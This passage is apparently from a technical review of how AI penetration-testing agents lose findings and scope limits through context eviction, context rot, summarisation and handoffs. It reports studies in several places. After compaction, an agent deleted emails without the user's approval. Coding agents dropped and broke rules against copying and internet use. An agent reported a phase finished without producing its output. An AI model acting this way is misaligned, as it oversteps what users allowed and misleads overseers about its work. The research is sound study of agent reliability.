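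Noumi and colleagues state that their curves are model predictions, not measurements, so the table's accuracy depends on the 28,000-token figure. Developers can use the table for planning by measuring δ on a few runs and calculating when the first phase will start to drop out of the context window.

### Testing the assumptions

Real phases differ in size, and their order matters. Suppose ten phases add up to the same 280,000 tokens, but one is a web crawl of 100,000 and the other nine take 20,000 each. If the crawl is the second phase, the last eight phases (80%) are visible at the end. If the crawl is the ninth phase, only the last five (50%) are visible. The equal-phase formula gives 60% in both cases. A large output late in a test therefore does more damage than the formula predicts, because it pushes out many small phases at once.

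The formula also treats a phase as lost as soon as any of it is missing. In the tenth equal phase, the window has room for six whole phases and another 20,000 tokens, so most of the fourth phase may still be there. Measured in tokens, 67% of the transcript survives, compared with 60% of the phases. The formula gives every phase the same weight, although the first network scan probably matters to more later decisions than the fourth failed exploit. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much useful engagement state remains.

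The assumption that the context window stores everything verbatim is less secure than it may appear. Anthropic's clearing rule, at its default trigger of 100,000 tokens, would take effect in the fourth phase and remove all but the last three tool results. The estimate of six visible phases would then be far too high for raw outputs and too low for the model's reasoning, which is not cleared. The assumption fails entirely with summaries, which Noumi and colleagues recommend for that reason.

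Noumi and colleagues also state that every mainstream provider keeps the most recent text. Current documentation does not support this for API users, since Anthropic and OpenAI refuse an over-long input by default. The automatic settings have not always worked this way either. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, which has an earlier wording of the documentation, describes a setting that dropped items from the middle of the conversation. In their discussion, Noumi and colleagues acknowledge that retention of the most recent text is an assumption.

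Most of the model still holds after this correction. If each phase takes at least 28,000 tokens and the harness stores it verbatim, no rule can fit more than six whole phases into 188,000 tokens. A harness that removed the middle might keep phases 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, and the share visible after ten phases would still be 60%. The agent would have its first map of the network and its latest work, but it might lose the credentials from the first hosts it captured. That could suit a penetration test better, but the formula describes a different kind of loss.

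The window size used in the formula is uncertain. OpenAI notes that on some models the automatic setting starts trimming early, because the API subtracts the model's maximum output from the input limit. A contributor to the forum thread on truncation says GPT-5 models split their advertised 400,000 tokens into 272,000 for input and 128,000 for output. With the same prompt and phase size, 272,000 tokens hold nine phases instead of the thirteen that 400,000 would hold.

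A larger window also tends to be given more text. Noumi and colleagues found that a larger window helped them far less than they expected, because raw traffic grows with the size of the target. If a target five times as large produced 140,000 tokens a phase, a million-token window would hold seven phases, about as many as the smaller window held. If a single phase produced more text than the window could hold, it would not fit even while the agent was working on it.

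The formula also assumes that the model can use whatever is still in its window. Noumi and colleagues cite studies in which recall declines well before any text leaves the window, so their estimate is probably optimistic on this point.

### Why the model cannot notice the loss

After a plain deletion, the model has only the shortened transcript. If an operator asked at step 220 whether the agent had found any credentials on host A, the model could answer only from steps 32 to 219, and an honest answer would be no. Telling the model to review its earlier findings would not help, because it would be reviewing the same text.

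Placeholders improve on this a little. Under Anthropic's clearing rule, the model at step 220 can still see that it read a settings file on host A and that the output is gone. It could read the file again with one command. But 216 of its 219 results would carry the same kind of placeholder, and nothing would show that this result contained a password. LangChain's similar rule, *Class ClearToolUsesEdit*, replaces each old result with "[cleared]" by default. One version of Microsoft's rule leaves only the tool names, so an agent that does nearly everything through a command line would see the same name over and over.

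Some Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, also receive a running count of the tokens they have left. Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Sonnet 5.5 do not. The count could prompt a model to write down its findings before space runs out. When Anthropic's memory tool is on, the API also gives an explicit warning shortly before it clears old results. Neither signal helps the agent recover findings that are already gone and were never saved.

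The harness has information about removed results that the model lacks. When Anthropic's API clears old results, its response gives the number of results and tokens removed, and Inspect keeps the whole history for comparison. Researchers could use such records to find the step at which each finding left the model's context, then check whether repeated scans and password guessing became more common afterwards. This would distinguish eviction from the other causes much more reliably than reading transcripts alone.

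## How findings go unused while still in the context window

An agent can fail to use a password that is still in its context window. Suppose the agent from the running example uses a model with a million-token window, so the harness never has to evict anything. When the agent reaches host B at step 220, the model receives about 231,000 tokens, including the settings file from host A, which is roughly 32,000 tokens from the start. The agent may still start guessing passwords instead of using the one in that file.

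Researchers call it context rot when a model makes less use of the information in its window as the window fills. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model has to find a planted fact in a long text. These tests are much tidier than a penetration test, but they help separate the effects of position, length and competing information.

### How a model picks out one line

A model writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, parts of the model called attention heads score every earlier token for relevance and convert the scores into shares that add up to one. Tokens with a large share have the most influence on what the model writes next. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the share of the text that holds the answer in a form equivalent to

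*a* = exp(*s*₀) / (exp(*s*₀) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

where *s*₀ is the score of that text and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else.

In an invented example, exp(*s*) is 100 for the line with the password and 0.002 for each unrelated token. That line gets 83% of the attention among 10,000 unrelated tokens and 33% among 100,000. If the agent has also collected four other passwords, each with a value of 80, the first password's share among 10,000 unrelated tokens drops to 23%, although the four extra lines add very little text. This is only a sketch, because real models combine many heads in many layers.

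### Position in the text

The best-known early study is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), they tested six model families, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, on finding an answer among several documents and looking up values in a list. Accuracy was highest when the answer was at the beginning or end of the input and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle.

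As the transcript grows, a finding's relative position shifts toward the start. The settings file is the newest text at step 20, exactly halfway through by step 52, and about 14% of the way in by step 220. Position alone seems unlikely to determine how much trouble the agent has with the password, because the total length keeps growing as well. If it did, the agent would have the most trouble around step 52 and less later.

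Later work found a weaker effect of position. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software, tested a planted fact at 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference across 18 models. In another of its tests, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single odd word, and they put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. Position still matters for some tasks, though probably less for looking up one distinctive fact.

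Position in the prompt might also explain why the chat models in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues favoured the most recent task, whereas experienced testers considered the whole situation and chose the most promising move. Deng and colleagues link the models' preference to research showing that attention concentrates on the beginning and end of a prompt.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. It never varied where the same finding appeared in a conversation to check whether the model's choice changed. The latest message always reported the result of the last command, and chat models ordinarily respond to the latest message. The model might therefore have stayed with the current service even if it had made full use of the earlier messages, which would be a planning fault.

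### Length

To isolate the effect of input length, Chroma's main experiments kept the question and the planted fact the same and varied the amount of surrounding text, using eight lengths for each model. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the fact had little wording in common.

That last result matters for penetration testing because an agent at host B is looking for a way to log in, not trying to recall what the settings file on host A contained. The connection between logging in and one line from an old file is indirect, so a standard test with matching wording would overstate how well the agent remembers.

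Chroma also used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered each question twice, once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the extracts. Letting models reason at length before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not give the dates of two events, although it did. This resembles the failure in the running example, since the model treated a fact in its window as unknown.

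The Claude models often declined to answer when they were uncertain, while the GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer when similar facts were present. In a penetration test, a model that declines to answer would probably search host A again, while one that answers wrongly would probably try to log in with the wrong password. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

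A larger comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), points the same way. It reports results for 26 models given 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.5% for DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate model at the longer length. Most models also invented answers more often. GLM 4.5 Air answered 3.4% of questions about things absent from the documents at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one.

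For long inputs, developers now most often quote results from MRCR, an OpenAI test. A long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the fourth poem on the same topic. The blog CodingFleet reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy was 98.1% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 83.1% at 64,000 to 128,000. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens.

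Scores vary widely among current models. For inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*, a list of published scores from October 2026, shows Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.8% and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna at 41.3%. An agent's exposure to context rot therefore depends a lot on which model it runs. But MRCR prompts specify exactly what to retrieve, so even a score of 98% doesn't show that a model would recall the old password at host B unprompted.

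### Similar findings and stale ones

A penetration-test transcript contains many similar lines, such as passwords for different accounts and ports on different hosts. Chroma tested how similar text affects accuracy by adding distractors, sentences that resemble the planted fact but don't answer the question. For a question about writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a professor. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer.

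Two of the four distractors turned up in wrong answers more often than the others, and the one describing advice its writer no longer believed in was not among them. An outdated result may therefore do less damage if the text marks it as outdated, but the evidence is slight because it comes from four sentences written for a single question.

Liu went further in separating the effect of competing statements from the effect of length, using five small open models. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The rest of the text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form about 51 different nouns.

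Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate with harmless filler, even at 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. Codes for other nouns made little difference. The share of attention that the correct statement received explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while text length explained 2% to 8%.

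These results probably overstate how badly the models read. Liu's description of the task doesn't include anything that would tell the model which of two codes for the river is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess and would be right about half the time. With dozens of conflicting codes, it would nearly always fail. The five models were also very small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters each. The experiment is better evidence that harmless text can have little effect on accuracy, at least for simple lookups, and that unlabelled contradictions can make any reader answer wrongly.

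*Unable to Forget* (2025) introduces a test in which a list pairs names with values, later entries replace earlier ones, and the model is asked directly for the latest value. Accuracy falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the updates lowers accuracy by about the same number of points. The paper also tests versions with a fixed input length and concludes that interference from old values lowers accuracy independently of length. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), the wrong answers are systematically values that the list has since replaced, and instructing the model to ignore old values helps only marginally.

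*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models it covers, old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones. More than 97% of the wrong retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty, so an operator reading the agent's reasoning would have little warning.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that models favour recent tasks, but both can be true because choosing what to do next is different from recalling a value. An agent could keep working on the service it scanned last while still using a password the client replaced an hour ago.

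In Chroma's tests on chat histories, models generally did best on the one question type of three that asked about facts updated during the chat, which suggests that they can handle a single change. Interference probably matters more for information that changes many times. In a penetration test, a host's operating system hardly ever changes, but sessions open, drop and reopen under different users. Errors from outdated information should be most common for sessions and access levels. For example, an agent that has opened five command lines on host A might send its next command to one that closed long ago.

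Old failures can also mislead the agent. Suppose a login on host B failed at step 30, before the agent had the right user name, and the transcript still contains the line "login failed". At step 220 the agent has new credentials, but it may rely on that old line and skip a login that would now work.

### Long records of failed attempts

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on difficult questions that required many searches, rather than on planted facts. The agents ran on four recent open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns per run.

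As the transcripts grew, but long before the context windows were full, more runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that it admitted it couldn't confirm. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Such endings were also common among the failures on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least 80% of its attempts, which means many of these agents stopped too early.

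Among transcripts of similar length, the agents generally gave up more often when more of their steps showed repeated failure or no progress. Hard questions produce both long transcripts and many failures, so this comparison can't prove that the earlier failures caused the agents to stop. Two other results make that explanation more likely. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely changed how often it gave up on BrowseComp (58.2% to 57.8%). All seven methods of shortening or dividing the transcript raised average accuracy for both models with detailed results. These methods usually also led the agents to search more, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

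Testers need a record of every failed attempt, but a one-line note of each takes far less text than the full command, output and reasoning.

In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *The Impact of Context Window Constraints on ReAct Agents*, Kose (2026) ran three models on 50 cryptography challenges and limited the transcript to 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens by deleting the oldest messages. GPT-5.1 solved 60% of the challenges at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 44% at both. Subtle mistakes in using tools, such as referring to an outdated variable, rose from 8 cases at 8,000 tokens to 23 at 64,000.

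Kose argues that a history full of failed attempts pushes an agent to repeat them. The mistake count only weakly supports this, because agents with larger limits ran longer and made more calls, so they had more chances to make mistakes. Success rates levelled off but did not fall, and each model attempted each puzzle only once per limit. The thesis also barely covers exploitation across several hosts. A short history may be enough for a cryptography puzzle, which is self-contained, but a history of 32,000 tokens would have dropped a password found on host A long before the agent reached host B.

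### The context-load study

The 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues reports the experiment that comes closest to the problem of lost engagement state. It used 50 padded tasks based on a separate copy of the GOAD practice network. Each task gave the model a description of the current state, accumulated findings and one instruction with a single correct response. For example, the model might have to find a service account's password in a tool's output and try to log in with it.

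Padding from real GOAD runs brought the input to loads of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the window. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each attempted every version three times. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to a load of 40%, then fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each further point of load. The table converts the loads into tokens.

| Load | GPT-4o (128,000 tokens) | Claude 3 Sonnet (200,000) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (1,000,000) | Accuracy, all three models |
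|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,800 | 20,000 | 100,000 | above 90% |
| 40% | 51,200 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 94% |
| 60% | 76,800 | 120,000 | 600,000 | 78% |
| 80% | 102,400 | 160,000 | 800,000 | 61% |

If the failure shares reported earlier (42%, 31% and 27%) held at every load above 40%, then at 80% load about 16% of all responses ignored earlier information, 12% relied on invented output and 11% used a wrong command.

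The decline is probably real. Deng and colleagues turned off most of the randomness in the models' replies, so the three runs at each load were likely similar. But even if each set of three runs counts as one, leaving 150 results per load (50 tasks for each of three models), the margin of error is about seven points, well below the drop from 94% to 61%.

It is much less certain that 40% of the context window marks a general boundary. That percentage means 51,200 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini, and the paper gives only the combined accuracy of the three models. If one model began to fail at a fifth of its window and another at two thirds, their average could still look like a steady decline from around 40%. By the 40% threshold, the agent with the million-token window should be safe at step 220, when it has filled only 23% of its window. Yet its transcript is longer than the entire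 window of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet. The risk to that agent depends on whether the fraction or the number of tokens matters, which can't be determined from the combined figures.

The padding came from other GOAD runs and probably contained the same kinds of hosts, accounts and passwords as the task itself, so a fuller window held more plausible wrong answers as well as more text. Rerunning the tasks with unrelated filler of the same length would separate the two effects. If the plausible wrong answers cause most of the damage, removing duplicates and outdated results could help as much as shortening the transcript.

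All three models date from 2024. Deng and colleagues tested the finished agent with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but report no load study for them. PentestGPT v2 still uses the 40% figure to decide when to start compressing its context. The MRCR scores suggest that newer models would start to fail later, but MRCR involves no tool output or commands, so it is hard to guess how much later.

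A live engagement could be easier or harder than these tasks. An agent that found a password itself has usually written about it in its own reasoning, so the transcript may contain several copies, whereas the model in the study was reading text it had not produced. But the study's instructions specified what to look for. At host B, no instruction mentions a settings file on host A, so the model has to make that connection before it can look for the password.

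## What is lost when a session is summarised or handed over

Many harnesses summarise a long transcript because a shorter one reduces both eviction and context rot. The summary goes either to the same agent (compaction) or to a fresh one (handoff). In both cases, the password from host A is lost unless the summary includes it.

### When harnesses summarise and what the next session receives

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a study of compaction in software tasks, gives the usual trigger as 90–95% of the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often summarise well before the window is full, to avoid context rot.

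An early trigger keeps the transcript short but leads to more summaries. With a 200,000-token window and 1,000 tokens per step, a 90% trigger produces one summary, at step 168, before the agent in the running example reaches host B. If each summary takes 3,000 tokens, a 40% trigger produces three, at about steps 68, 133 and 198, and all three have to include the password.

The model that does the work usually also writes the summary. In the set-up that Salle and colleagues treat as standard, the harness asks the agent to summarise its work, then starts a fresh context with the system instructions, the summary and a request to continue. *RECAP* (2026) describes a version that also keeps the original task prompt and the last step. The prompt in that version asks for a concise summary of progress and key decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data. It does not ask for failed attempts,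 though a careful model might list some under constraints.

After writing a new summary, the *RECAP* harness deletes the previous one, so anything the new summary omits is no longer in the model's context. Widely used coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI also build each summary on the one before, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

A cheaper model can write the summaries, but this can lower the agent's score. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write them for three larger models on PaperBench, a benchmark that scores agents from 0 to 1 on reproducing research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by more than half, to 0.18. These scores are rough because they come from three papers with two runs each.

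### Details that tend to vanish

At step 168 the model has to choose what to keep, before the agent finds a reused password on host B at step 220. *Context Compaction Theory* formalises this constraint by having the agent commit to a summary before the later question arrives, so the choice of what to keep cannot depend on the question.

*KVMem* (2026) describes the consequence. If *C*(*H*) is the summary of a history *H*, two different histories can have the same summary:

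*H*₁ ≠ *H*₂, but *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂)

Suppose the settings file contains one password in *H*₁ and a different one in *H*₂, and both summaries read "found database credentials on host A; no new access". The model receives identical text, so it can't work out the password from the summary, however well it reasons. A longer summary is less likely to omit such details but takes up more of the context window.

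Exact strings are especially vulnerable to summarising. Paraphrasing "host A runs an old web server" does little harm, but a password, password hash, file path or network address is useless if one character is wrong.

A summary can merge several failed login attempts into a single line, such as "logins on host B failed". The next session may then repeat them all or give up on logging in to that host.

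A model's reasoning is often the only record of why it rejected a path. In one test, Salle and colleagues deleted the earlier reasoning before the model wrote its summary. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models did not get worse. Losing this reasoning may do more harm in a penetration test, because an agent that no longer knows why it dropped a path can't tell whether a new finding reopens it.

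There seems to be no published count of how often penetration-testing agents lose each kind of detail. The best measurements come from software work, where the loss may do less damage. Salle and colleagues varied the token count that triggers summarisation from 160,000 to 380,000 and found no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 summarised many times per run at the lowest setting. They attribute this to the code being on disk, where an agent that has forgotten its progress can read it again.

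After a session is summarised or handed over, a penetration-testing agent can't always recover the details that were left out. It can repeat a scan, and a settings file it read earlier is probably still on the target host, but it has to know that the file is worth rereading. A failed login usually leaves no record on the testing machine unless the harness keeps a log that the agent can open.

### Scope limits

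Summaries seem to drop prohibitions more often than goals. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction and used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before the compaction. Another model call checked whether each instruction appeared in the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Scope limits in a penetration test are instructions of the last kind.

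The same paper tracked three rules through a programming benchmark: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. The rules were in the user's first message, which the harness discarded at compaction. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

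A rule missing from a summary doesn't always cause a violation. In these programming runs, agents that broke the rules began doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the violation may even cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

An experiment with an email inbox gives stronger evidence that an agent behaves differently when it loses a rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

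The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which may explain why a reminder was not always enough.

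Wang and colleagues report that summaries and other shortening methods kept an average of only 17% of such instructions in their larger tests, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. The difference probably has several causes. The larger tests used mostly small open models and inserted instructions into unrelated text, and two of the methods did not use a model to write summaries and kept none of the inserted instructions. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another. None of these percentages should be taken as the rate for a penetration test.

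No known penetration-test record shows an agent crossing a scope limit after a summary dropped it, although company incident reports could still contain one. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests a related problem in 30 simulated engagements where the agent can reach the flag only by doing something the client has forbidden. It varies whether the instructions contain a scope limit and how they phrase it. It does not isolate the effect of a summary, so a violation could mean that the agent ignored a limit it could still read.

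The risk depends partly on where the limit is written. A list of permitted addresses in the system instructions survives compaction in all the designs described so far, because the harness copies those instructions unchanged. A client's later message, such as "leave the payroll server alone today", survives only if the summary includes it. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of the user's constraints by extracting them into a separate list and adding it after each summary. Enforcing the limit in software outside the model, as Noumi and colleagues recommend, would protect the client even when the list is incomplete.

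### The arithmetic of summaries

The saturation model of Noumi and colleagues shows how much room summaries save. In the design they recommend, a short-lived agent handles each phase and stores its raw evidence in files. It passes a summary of at most *s* tokens to a coordinating agent, which never reads the raw evidence. If the raw evidence from a phase takes δ tokens, the number of phases that fit in the coordinator's window grows by a factor of

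δ / *s* = 28,000 / 1,500 ≈ 19

The smaller window's 188,000 tokens of usable space can hold either six whole phases of raw text or 125 phase summaries. A million-token window holds 35 phases of raw text, so summaries in the smaller window still cover more than three times as many phases.

These figures give the number of summaries but not how many facts are lost in each. A 1,500-token summary is about 5% of the length of the phase it replaces, and the share of the findings it can hold depends on the size of the target. If one line with a host's address and open ports takes 15 tokens, 100 hosts fill the summary and leave no room for passwords or failed attempts. The calculation fits a test of one web application better than a test of a large network.

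Noumi and colleagues also consider a phase that is too large for one window, such as the first reading of a big code repository. They split the material into batches and pass a summary from each batch to the next. If each round keeps a fraction λ of the facts it receives, the share of the first batch's facts that remains at batch *m* is

λ^(*m*−1)

If 85% of the facts survive from each batch to the next (λ = 0.85), a rate they call generous, 52% (0.85⁴) of the first batch's facts remain at the fifth batch. The table gives the results for this rate and two higher ones.

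| Facts kept in each round | Left at batch 2 | Left at batch 5 | Left at batch 10 | Left at batch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 52% | 23% | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 83% |

The nineteenfold gain and the 85% decay apply to different designs. When the coordinating agent keeps the summary of every phase unchanged, each fact is summarised only once. The decay begins when a model summarises text that already contains a summary, as the common coding agents do. It would also begin for the coordinating agent once its own context window filled up.

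Noumi and colleagues chose the 85% for illustration and did not measure it. They have written and tested the code for batches, but Inspectra doesn't use it yet because every repository so far has fitted into one batch.

The programming benchmark of Salle and colleagues gives a rough check on whether each compaction loses a constant share of the rules. On average, the summaries contained 69% of the three rules after the first compaction, 36% after the tenth, 20% after the fifteenth and 12% after the thirtieth. If each compaction had kept 69% of what was left, only about 3% would have remained after the tenth. The loss was therefore heavy at first and then much slower than a constant rate would predict.

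This may be because a rule that the model selected as important for one summary is likely to be selected again for the next. The figures also average over three models that keep very different amounts, and a model that keeps nearly everything raises the average in later rounds. For a penetration test, this suggests that the first summary after a discovery matters most, because later summaries in the chain can't recover a password that it omits.

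Noumi and colleagues conclude that any fact that must last to the end of a test should bypass the summaries, and that the harness should supply it word for word from stored records each time. They also describe a complete handoff failure, in which an agent sometimes reports that it has finished a phase without having written the output. The next stage then skips a whole class of vulnerabilities, and the result looks like a clean test. In Inspectra, a small piece of ordinary code detects the missing file and writes an empty record with a warning.

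### CHAP

*Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, a paper by Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, is the most direct test of handoffs in penetration testing. It presents CHAP (context handoff for autonomous penetration testing). The agents work in shifts, and each leaves a written protocol for the next.

An agent can request a handoff at a checkpoint, such as after gaining access to a machine or getting stuck. The harness also forces one when the transcript exceeds 30,000 tokens. The model in the experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex mini, has a context window of 400,000 tokens, so the automatic handoff came at 7.5% of its capacity. Vangeli and colleagues set the limit this low so that handoffs would occur on every target, and they acknowledge that some may have come too early as a result.

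A separate agent writes the protocol. Its instructions ask for much of what a generic summary may omit:

- the current user, host and privileges
- the systems and services found so far
- open sessions, with their names
- successful and failed attempts
- credentials, ports and other findings that nobody has tried yet

They also tell the agent to save space by cutting explanation rather than facts. This preserves passwords but could remove the reasons for rejecting a path.

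Each new agent receives the standard instructions and all earlier protocols, and the protocol writer must not repeat anything in an earlier protocol. Because no protocol summarises another, the repeated decay in the formula doesn't occur. But an outdated entry, such as one for a session that has since closed, stays in the text unless a later protocol corrects it.

In one published protocol, an agent attacking a software-build server handed over at step 61. In well under 500 words, the protocol lists the server's version and open ports, a working way to read files, a failed login and an unexamined port. It also records that the agent had read flag.txt and rejected the contents because they did not match the expected format, and it quotes the string exactly. The next agent submitted the correct flag at step 98. Vangeli and colleagues do not say whether it was the same string, but if it was,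 a summary reading "no flag found" would have omitted the answer.

The CHAP paper compares CHAP with the same agent without handoffs on 11 targets from AutoPenBench, which were made harder by removing hints and closing unintended shortcuts. Each version made two full runs, with a limit of 220 steps per target.

| Result | Without handoffs | With CHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Targets solved per run | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) |
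| Different targets solved over two runs | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) |
| Average steps in successful attempts | 82.2 | 101.6 |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost of a failed attempt | $1.31 | $0.86 |

The gain is one target out of eleven per run, which could easily be chance, because results vary a lot even within one method. The agent without handoffs solved three targets in each of its two runs, but it solved only one target in both. Across the two runs, each method solved five different targets.

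The 32.4% saving is better supported, since a shorter transcript makes every call cheaper. It came entirely from failed attempts, which use up most of the 220 steps. Successful attempts cost more with CHAP. The saving is still useful because a tester can't know in advance which attempts will succeed. Including failures, the total cost per solved target was roughly $1.90 with CHAP and $3.70 without.

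Vangeli and colleagues attribute the roughly 20 extra steps in successful attempts with CHAP to information lost at the handoff, which the new agent needs to reorient itself. This is plausible, as these attempts averaged one handoff each. But they did not identify which details were lost, and the two average step counts cover partly different targets. Comparing step counts on the four targets that both methods solved would be fairer.

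The experiment provides little evidence about the password problem because each target is a single host. Two targets require the agent to discover credentials before it can use the main weakness. The agent without handoffs solved one of them, and the agent with handoffs solved neither. These attempts are too few to show that handoffs lose credentials, but they don't support the idea that handoffs preserve them either.

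The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary summaries, so it can't show whether the detailed protocol helped or whether any shortening at 30,000 tokens would have worked as well. Vangeli and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their results preliminary.

### Sessions in ARTEMIS

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and more realistic trial on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. Their Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professional testers with several agents, including the team's own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks their findings before submission.

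ARTEMIS ends a session when the supervisor declares that it has finished, either because it thinks it has found enough or because it can find nothing more. If time remains, the harness summarises the whole context, clears it and starts a new session from the summary. The supervisor also keeps notes and a to-do list, and can search its own history. ARTEMIS also summarises its context within sessions, though Lin and colleagues give few details about how.

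Starting a new session when the supervisor judges the work done deals with early stopping, which is a different problem from a full context window. The other agents tended to stop early, with Codex finishing in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. But the supervisor's summary may carry its judgement that the work is done into the next session. One configuration of ARTEMIS switches to a different supervising model at each new session, which might help, although Lin and colleagues give diversity as the reason for switching.

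That configuration submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals in the first ten hours. A second configuration used GPT-5 throughout and scored 53.2 points, compared with 38.6 for Codex and 19.4 for CyAgent with the same model. ARTEMIS differs from those agents in its sub-agents, prompts and checks as well as its sessions. Lin and colleagues did not run a version without the summaries, so the scores can't show how much the sessions contributed or what they lost.

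No agent left the permitted scope during the trial. The instructions listed the permitted address ranges, a researcher watched every run and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. The result is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show that each summary preserved the scope limits.

ARTEMIS also leaves less for a summary to preserve, because its supervisor assigns a sub-agent as soon as a scan turns up something promising. One of the best human testers noticed a directory server, logged it as worth investigating later and never went back to it. ARTEMIS found a directory server that accepted anonymous access and followed it up at once. This speed also has a drawback, since ARTEMIS sometimes reported a minor weakness and moved on before finding a serious one on the same machine. Acting early would not have helped with the password from host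 A, which had no use until the agent reached host B.

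## Records of findings kept outside the transcript

Findings saved to an external record on disk survive both context eviction and careless summaries. The remaining danger is that the agent fails to retrieve them and, for example, guesses passwords on host B when the correct one is already in its files.

The agent uses a finding only if it wrote the finding down, the finding appears in the prompt when it matters, and the model acts on it:

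P(used) = P(written) × P(shown) × P(acted on)

Each factor is conditional on the previous step succeeding. If, for illustration, the three chances are 90%, 50% and 90%, the agent uses the password about 41% of the time. A flawless database would raise the first chance to 100% but the total to only 45%, while showing the agent the password every time would raise the total to 81%.

Showing the model everything would rule out retrieval failure, but it would also bring back the long prompts that cause context rot, so most designs need a rule for choosing what to show. The usual method for ordinary documents is similarity search. Software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages closest to the current question.

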